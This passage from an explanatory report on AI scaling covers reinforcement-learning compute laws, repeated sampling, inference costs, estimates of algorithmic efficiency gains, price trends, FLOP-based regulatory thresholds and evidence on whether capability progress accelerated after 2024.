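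The law also suggests giving RL a larger share of the compute budget as the budget grows, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. By comparison, Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Chess puzzles are much narrower than a general model's tasks, so the chess shares may not carry over.

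Shen and colleagues used the straight-line formula because they could not identify the ceiling for most of their models. Their runs ended before the curve began to flatten, and many ceilings fit the early part of a sigmoid equally well. Suppose two runs both have a B of 1.7. One will eventually gain 30 points and has its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the other will gain 60 points and has its midpoint at 15,000. After 2,000 GPU-hours they have gained 1.8 and 1.9 points, a difference too small to measure, but after 100,000 they have gained 29 and 58.

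Only the models with 20 million parameters trained long enough to show a ceiling. This ceiling ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 across ten runs and was higher for models with lower pretraining loss. Finding it for the larger models would have taken about ten times as much RL compute per run. A developer with a short RL run likewise cannot tell how much further RL would improve the model.

### Many attempts at one problem

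Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while answering. The simplest way to use more is to sample several answers and count a problem as solved if any of them is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of attempts, not parameters. If p is 1%, this probability is 15% for 16 attempts and 92% for 256.

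The average over a whole test rises much more slowly, because problems differ in difficulty. Before RL, Qwen3-14B solved AIME 2024 problems on 15.7% of single attempts. If every problem had that same chance, 16 attempts would solve 93% of them, but Cheng and colleagues measured 51%. The remaining gains come from hard problems that the model solves very rarely, so the average pass rate is not enough to predict how much additional sampling will help.

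In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RL raised single-attempt scores but that the original model solved more problems when both models had many attempts. This suggested that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 1,024 attempts per problem. BoxNet is a planning puzzle about moving boxes to their targets. "After RL" refers to the RL run on mathematics alone.

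| Percentage solved | 1 attempt | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, before RL | 15.7 | 32.3 | 51.4 | 66.1 | 75.9 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2024, after RL | 33.5 | 54.2 | 67.2 | 74.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, before RL | 12.0 | 22.8 | 33.2 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025, after RL | 24.0 | 36.6 | 51.2 | 64.6 | 74.5 | 83.3 |
| BoxNet, before RL | 3.8 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 25.2 | 30.1 | 34.0 |
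| BoxNet, after RL | 9.9 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 33.9 | 40.5 | 51.0 |

The original model overtakes the trained one on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025 or BoxNet. The AIME gaps at 1,024 attempts are weak evidence either way, because each is only two problems out of 30. On AIME 2024, the original model solved one of those two problems in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in one. On BoxNet, the trained model solved 51 of 100 puzzles and the original solved 34, so RL can also widen the range of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts. RL may have done this here without creating new strategies, by making very rare ones more common.

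### Training once or sampling every time

The same table allows a comparison between training and test-time compute. On all three tests, one attempt after RL matched about four attempts before it. With more attempts, the ratio varies by test. On AIME 2024, it is still about four at 16 attempts after RL, but by 1,024 attempts RL has no advantage left. On BoxNet, 64 attempts after RL match 1,024 before it, a factor of 16. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, four attempts before RL beat one attempt afterward by 23 points, partly because repeated guesses will eventually include the right option.

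If the training saves three attempts per question, the compute saved exceeds the compute used for training after roughly 2.2 million questions. The 200 training steps each used 512 problems with 16 answers per problem, for 1.64 million answers in total. Learning from an answer takes three times the compute of writing it, so writing these answers and learning from them took about as much compute as writing 6.6 million answers. This estimate ignores attention and assumes that answers stay the same length, although they grew longer during training.

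The count also assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer among four. That may be easy for a program with a complete set of tests. For a mathematics problem without a known answer, the four attempts are less useful than the table indicates. This doesn't affect the trained model, which gives only one answer.

### Why long answers favor larger models

A model can also use more test-time compute by reasoning at greater length. Studies in 2024 counted the cost in FLOP and concluded that small models with long reasoning or many samples were often the most economical choice. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, objected that these studies left out the time a chip spends rereading the KV cache. They convert that time into equivalent FLOP. For a single answer of L tokens to a short prompt, their formula comes to

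cost ≈ 2NL + ½ · (r + I) · b · L²

N is the number of parameters and b is the size of the cache in bytes per token. I is the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to read one byte, about 300 on current chips. r is the number of query heads that share each set of keys and values, which is small compared with I. L is squared because the model rereads the cache for each of L tokens, and the cache holds L/2 tokens on average. The formula leaves out the time spent reading the parameters, on the assumption that a busy server shares that time among many users.

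For a 32,000-token answer, the cache takes 3.5 GB in the smallest Qwen3 model in the study (0.6 billion parameters) and 8 GB in the largest (32 billion).

| Model | Parameter FLOP | Cache reads (equivalent FLOP) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ |

The larger model has 53 times the parameters, but its answer takes only 2.4 times as much compute. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by a factor of just 1.18, so a small model saves little compute on a long answer. Sadhukhan and colleagues also compare a 14-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one. By the older count, the compute that produces 8,000 tokens from the larger model produces about 24,000 from the smaller one, which is often enough to solve a hard problem. By their count, it produces only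 about 9,000 from the smaller model.

One study found that, on AIME 2024, it was better to increase model size to 14 billion parameters before using longer reasoning or more attempts. Choosing models this way reduced the resources needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The study's formula also distinguishes longer reasoning from more attempts. Eight answers of 4,000 tokens contain as many tokens as one answer of 32,000, but the single answer needs eight times as many cache reads.

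The apparent capability threshold at 14 billion parameters depends heavily on the design of the cache. Among Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the best size was 7 billion parameters, because that model's cache is unusually small. Smaller Qwen3 models became competitive again with sparse attention, which rereads only part of the cache.

Newer designs weaken the effect further. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has a very small cache, the same formula adds only about 13% to the parameter compute for a 32,000-token answer, so compute is still close to linear in answer length at that point. The analysis also assumes large servers. On a personal computer with one user, reading the parameters can take most of the time, and a small model may be better.

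### A new regime or a new axis?

Reasoning models add RL compute and test-time compute as resources to measure, so their scores will look like a new regime if plotted against pretraining compute alone. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-14B scored 14.3% on AIME 2024 before RL, 33.1% after RL on mathematics, and 46.2% after RL on mathematics and programming. All three models have the same pretraining compute, so their scores form a vertical jump on that plot, but each run climbs gradually when plotted against RL compute.

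A new regime would require the relationship between the resources to change at some level of ability, for example if RL barely improved models above a certain pretraining loss but greatly improved models below it. Shen and colleagues found that RL achieved little when it started from weakly pretrained models, but the gains grew steadily with pretraining, and smooth formulas described them well. However, they did not fit a formula with a break for comparison, and the largest model used to fit the law had 680 million parameters. A break could still exist at the scale of frontier models, where no one has published a similar sweep.

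The old plots also leave out what a model gains from training on a larger model's outputs. Cheng and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-14B on 40,000 worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, without any RL. It scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, well above both RL runs, although its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 29.4% to 18.8%. Much of the gain in mathematics came from compute already used for the larger model, which is not counted in the smaller model's training compute.

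## Do the resources needed for an ability fall after it is first reached?

Most studies find that the training compute needed to match an existing model falls severalfold each year, though estimates of the annual reduction range from under 2-fold to about 60-fold. Part of the fall comes from designs that help large models more than small ones, and in one documented case a new architecture changed the scaling exponent. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen quickly, but it is unclear whether the price of a finished task is still falling.

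### Moving along a curve and shifting it

Spending more compute on the same method moves a model along its scaling curve, while a better method shifts the whole curve. The efficiency gain is the factor by which the better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Under the invented law used earlier, L = 1.5 + 100 · C^(−0.1), a model trained with 10²² FLOP has a loss of 2.13 nats. Tripling the compute lowers the loss to 2.07, and so does keeping the original compute and switching to a method with an efficiency gain of 3.

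Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has improved by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Together, these rates would multiply effective compute by 10 to 30 each year.

A single number can describe the gain only if the old and new curves have the same exponent. Suppose the old method's excess loss is A₁·C^(−α₁) and the new method's is A₂·C^(−α₂). Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute the old method needs to match a new model trained with C FLOP:

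gain = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) · C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute, so experiments on small models will understate the gain for large ones.

### Three ways to estimate the gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the parameter count N and token count D in the Chinchilla scaling law with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with publication year. Fitting this formula to the losses of language models from 2012 to 2023 gave an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. The exponents do not change with time, so the formula treats all progress as a parallel shift. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion essay from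 Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Direct matching requires fewer assumptions. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combined estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each index level, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights he chose was 57-fold a year.

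These lines are based on very few models. At one level, six models released within seven months gave a fall of about 30,000-fold a year. Leaving out that level would reduce the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute about a month after Grok 4's release, which would compound to an even more extreme gain of 244 million-fold over twelve months.

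Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the short life of individual tests, which soon become too easy to separate new models. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting 1,324 scores with

score = σ(a·(M − H))

where σ is the sigmoid function, M is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty and a is a slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

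They then estimated the efficiency gain in three steps.

1. Within a family of models that share a training method, they fitted M = k·ln(C) + b. The slope k shows how much capability extra compute buys. It averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models.
2. They held k at that value and calculated b, the quality of the method, for the leading models of each period. It rose by 0.297 a year.
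3. They asked how much extra compute would have raised capability by the same amount. The answer is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

The result depends heavily on k, because the less capability compute adds, the more of the observed progress must be attributed to the method. The first two Llama generations gave gains of 5 and 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues did not know why Llama 3.1 differed so much and were suspicious of its estimate, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50 a year.

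### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Evidence | Annual efficiency gain | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Stitched capability scale | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Later models matched to earlier ones, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) | 2 to 200 for his own forecast of 20 |

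The range in the first row is a later recalculation that Epoch AI reports. The third row measures something different from the first. Scher distinguishes catching up, or reaching an ability that some model already has, from progress at the frontier, which concerns how much more a developer can achieve on a given budget with better methods.

Catching up can be faster because a follower can train on the leading model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A 60-fold yearly rate for catching up therefore doesn't mean that a leading developer gets 60 times as much from its own budget each year.

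Benchmark scores also include gains from reasoning training, while a count of training compute leaves out the compute used to generate long answers. A critic in the discussion under Scher's post raised this and added that newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks or have seen the questions. The critic still forecast that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold within a year, and agreed that 3-fold was too low an estimate for catching up.

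Controlled experiments give much smaller numbers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models from scratch with public training recipes and text collections dating from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. At that budget, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the whole period, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but they tested this on benchmark scores, where 88% of the variation was additive, and gains that add up on a score need not multiply in compute.

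These runs avoid much of the guesswork about companies' methods and budgets, but they are tiny by current standards. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. They also point out that many improvements in model design mainly make larger runs possible and barely show up in small ones.

### A new architecture that changed the exponent

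The clearest evidence of gains that grow with scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They first removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most removals less than doubled the requirement. Moving from an older design, the LSTM, to the modern transformer with all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for 2012 to 2023.

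A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary. LSTMs were a standard design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. To see whether the LSTM's disadvantage grows with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from the loss and fitted power laws to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

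| Design | Scaling exponent | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The "early" transformer is the modern one with four later improvements reversed. Those improvements hardly changed the exponent, whereas replacing the LSTM with a transformer raised it by about a third. When the first two rows are put into the formula for the gain, an early transformer comes out about 14 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 60 times at 10¹⁸, 280 times at 10²⁰ and 1,300 times at 10²².

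This documented change of slope happened because researchers replaced one design with another, and it had nothing to do with a capability threshold. Each design stayed close to its own straight line over the whole measured range, and the exponents differed among models far too small to solve a math word problem or write a working program.

Gundlach and colleagues used these results to reconstruct the gains available at 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They attribute a factor of 352 to replacing LSTMs with transformers that followed the 2020 advice on model size, 3.7 to adopting the Chinchilla split between parameters and text, and 2.6 to the other changes they included. The product is about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The Chinchilla change also helps more at larger budgets, because it corrects a misallocation that grows with the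 budget rather than simply changing an exponent.

The largest runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the reconstruction extrapolates nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the data to reach its 2023 figure. Making the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, changes the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. Researchers have spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that the transformer's curve is steeper over the measured range is much more certain than the total.

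If gains depend on scale, a rate per year partly reflects how fast budgets grow. A developer still training at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better methods, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would imply for hardware over the same period. The rate also depends on which architecture is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with the same design. The efficiency gain of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but against dense transformers it is always 2-fold, so its annual growth is zero.

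Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes a similar problem in image recognition, where a high accuracy target makes better methods look more important because early models might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

Scale-dependent designs cannot be the whole explanation. In its essay on AI progress, Epoch AI notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. The author's best guess for the total gain, including later stages of training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

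### The cost of running a model at a given level

For users, the relevant cost is the price of an answer, and prices per token have fallen steeply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, at $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 in February 2025. The later model is far more capable, yet its price is 600 times lower, a fall of about 3.9-fold a year. The median price fell at least as fast, from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, though the median also depends on which models companies chose to offer.

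Holding the benchmark score fixed gives a closer measure of what an existing ability costs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open models, where competition leaves less room for changes in profit margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain was about 3-fold a year.

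Raw prices can fall much faster than that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score chosen. Cheaper chips, pricing decisions and training small models for longer all contribute. Longer training can lower the price of an answer without lowering total compute.

Neither kind of price measures what users pay to complete a task, because models differ in how many tokens they generate. If a new reasoning model costs a quarter as much per token but generates ten times as many tokens, the task costs 2.5 times as much. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of matching older scores fell.

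*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated the price per completed task, adjusting for quality. It multiplied each model's posted price by the number of output tokens the model used on a fixed set of tests. The central estimate was a rise from April 2025, but the uncertainty range included a fall about twice as large. Two thirds of the observations used token counts that were measured later and applied to earlier months, and the series covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been among the cheapest for their quality. These data don't show whether the price per task rose or fell. They also don't contradict the finding for fixed scores, because a quality-adjusted index tracks a changing set of models, while the price of reaching a fixed score depends only on the cheapest model that can reach it.

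The cost of doing well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a model can infer a rule from a few examples, has fallen sharply. OpenAI's o3 preview did well only at a very high cost per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98% at $0.52 per task, a result verified by ARC Prize, which runs the test. Two results are too few to estimate an annual rate of decline, and they do not show how much of the saving came from better methods, cheaper hardware or training aimed at puzzles of this kind.

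### How long a smaller developer has to wait

The rate of efficiency gain also determines how soon a developer with less compute can match a leading model. If the required compute falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with 1/R of the leader's compute can match the model after log R / log g years. The table applies this formula to the rates above.

| Annual fall in required compute | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a hundredth |
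|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 57-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

The same calculation is relevant to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their lag behind the best closed models depends on their developers' budgets, how quickly they catch up, and when companies release their models, so the delay between releases is not a direct measure of efficiency.

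### Legal lines drawn in FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is fixed, so models trained just below it become more capable as methods improve. If required compute falls 3-fold a year, an ability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3.7 × 10²³ three years later, and if it falls 6-fold a year, about 4.6 × 10²². A developer could then build an equally capable model with far less compute than the threshold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a stricter proposal in which states would ban training above a set amount of compute, and argues that they would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improve. Each reduction would require inspectors to monitor smaller groups of chips. Barnett expects that compute-based controls would no longer be feasible if a single consumer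 chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

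## Does faster progress since 2024 show that scaling changed?

On Epoch AI's main index, the best language models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This faster yearly progress could have happened without any change in how performance depends on compute. To check whether that relationship changed, outsiders would need to know how much compute each leading model took to train, and for most of them no reliable figure exists.

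### What goes into a yearly trend

Unlike a scaling law, a yearly trend also depends on how fast developers add resources. Suppose a capability index rises by k points whenever effective compute (training compute times the efficiency gain) grows tenfold. Then

points per year = k × (log₁₀ G + log₁₀ H)

Each year, training compute grows by a factor of G and efficiency improves by a factor of H. Only k describes the returns to compute. The first row below is an invented starting point, and each of the other two rows doubles its rate in a different way.

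| Case | Compute growth per year (G) | Efficiency gain per year (H) | Points per tenfold (k) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 10 | 10 |
| Inputs grow faster | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10 | 20 |
| Returns rise | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 20 | 20 |

A graph of the index over time would look the same in the last two cases, but every scaling exponent stays constant when only the inputs grow faster. With k fixed, doubling the index's yearly gain requires squaring the yearly growth in effective compute, here from 10-fold to 100-fold. If the increase came from spending alone, spending would have to grow 40-fold a year. But H covers everything that a count of training compute leaves out, including better data and longer reasoning at test time.

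### The capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on the common scale of benchmark difficulty that Ho and colleagues devised. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scored 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to those scores, trying 5,000 possibilities for the date where they meet.

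| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 8, 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

When Epoch resampled the 17 points, two lines fit better than one 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the criterion. Epoch did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, and Ho and colleagues had warned that real accelerations may be more continuous than one sharp break. The early scores are also imprecise. Chinchilla's, for example, is 111, with an interval from 90 to 116.

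GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that November. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, scored 167 in Epoch's September 2026 figures. Scores can differ by a point or so between editions of the index. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, so the first model at the Critical level arrived roughly on the trend that began in 2024.

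### Task horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with others at METR, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes, because the hour refers to the human. METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, and fits

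chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where σ is the sigmoid function, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

The rate of growth depends on where the data start and on which tasks METR includes. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The first figure for the new tasks relies on old estimates for the three earliest models.

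| Models released since | Doubling time, old set of 170 tasks | Doubling time, new set of 228 tasks | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take.

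In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That is at most about a third of a doubling, so it barely affects the trend.

The ceiling of the task set is a bigger problem. No task takes a person more than 30 hours, and the best models fail few of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, but only about 7 without the publicly available tasks. When METR counted the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the fitted curve became steeper and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16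 hours were unreliable.

Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024, so part of that year's acceleration may come from using time to measure ability. This can't explain all of the faster progress, because horizons also doubled every three to four months beyond the easy stretch, going from one hour in February 2025 to 12 hours a year later.

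METR updated its time-horizon results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

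Figures from working researchers show shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Applying METR's formula to those figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. These estimates are crude, and the March value lies outside the range of the data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a stronger claim about 80% success, finding that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

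### Did reasoning models start a new regime?

The best case for a new regime comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested each curve's forecasts against later data. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), the best forecasts came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. However, several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch notes that reinforcement learning, test-time compute and written-out reasoning all grew over the same few months.

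The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not targeted. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But a general improvement in returns to compute should have sped up progress on WeirdML too. The three measures that did accelerate lean toward mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

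The timing seems to count against reasoning models as the explanation for faster progress. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend in horizons began around February or March 2024, while OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September. Epoch's interval for the ECI break also ends before that release, in August.

That objection is weaker than it looks, because a fit that forces two lines to meet will put the bend too early if scores actually jumped. At Epoch's two rates, a 3-point jump in September would put the fitted bend in April, five months too early. A better objection is that some models without reasoning were already on the faster trend. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132 on the ECI in May 2024, five points above the version of GPT-4 Turbo released that April, although the uncertainty in each score is larger than the gap.

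The index and the horizons both show an acceleration in 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measurements were independent. *General capability and capabilities generally* suggests that a shared measurement flaw could explain the acceleration in both, because benchmark designers choose their tests with current models in mind.

The other reading is that RL gave a temporary boost. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL compute was under 4% of its pretraining compute, so a developer starting there can multiply RL compute by ten while raising total training compute by only a third. Once RL takes a large share of the budget, RL compute can grow no faster than the budget. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* therefore predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If returns have changed permanently, the trend should stay steep after that. Growth in the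 ECI had not slowed by September 2026, but this is only weak evidence for a new regime, because efficiency may also have been rising faster.

### What outsiders know about training compute

Epoch's data include compute estimates for some of the models in both series. The horizons below come from METR's old task set.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 50% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
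| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 | 56 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | 137 |

Training compute explains little of how these models rank. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4 on both measures with a fifth of the compute, and xAI's Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much as GPT-5 but scored lower. Epoch also estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier and scored 137. Most of the progress in this period must therefore have come from better methods and data, from RL, or from test-time compute, which these totals omit.

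The estimates are too rough to show whether returns to compute changed. Epoch puts GPT-5 at between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if the GPT-4 figure were exact, GPT-5 could have used anywhere from about the same compute as GPT-4 to almost ten times as much. The 24-point gain between them works out to 25 points per tenfold increase in compute at the high end of that range and 49 at the central estimate. At the low end, the rate is undefined because compute did not increase. Both rates are also too high as measures of the effect of compute, because much of the gain had other causes.

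Epoch inferred the compute of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus from their benchmark scores, so using those estimates to test how scores depend on compute would be circular.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. For Anthropic's Mythos, *Over eight months of progress in two* can quote only a guess of around 10²⁷ FLOP by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI has published no training compute figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it placed at the High level, or for Astra. To fit performance against compute across the Critical threshold, outsiders would need both scores and compute figures for several models from one family on each side of it. They have scores for a few such models but not the compute figures.

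### An outside review at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding, that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

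The evidence is less clear from released models alone. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warns that Mythos is a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in compute. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public data could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

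METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that faster researchers also need more compute for experiments, separate from the compute for the final training run. In his model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, so doubling effective labor alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.46, while doubling both inputs would double it. After counting the extra experiments, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

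If either account is right, a capability threshold did affect the pace of progress, because models became good enough to help with research. This would change the yearly trend through H, with k staying the same. The effect would have to be surprisingly large, however. In the round-number example, with compute still growing 4-fold a year, a 1.9-fold speedup would require efficiency to improve about 20-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If k also rose, a smaller improvement in efficiency would be enough, and the published evidence cannot rule out such a rise.

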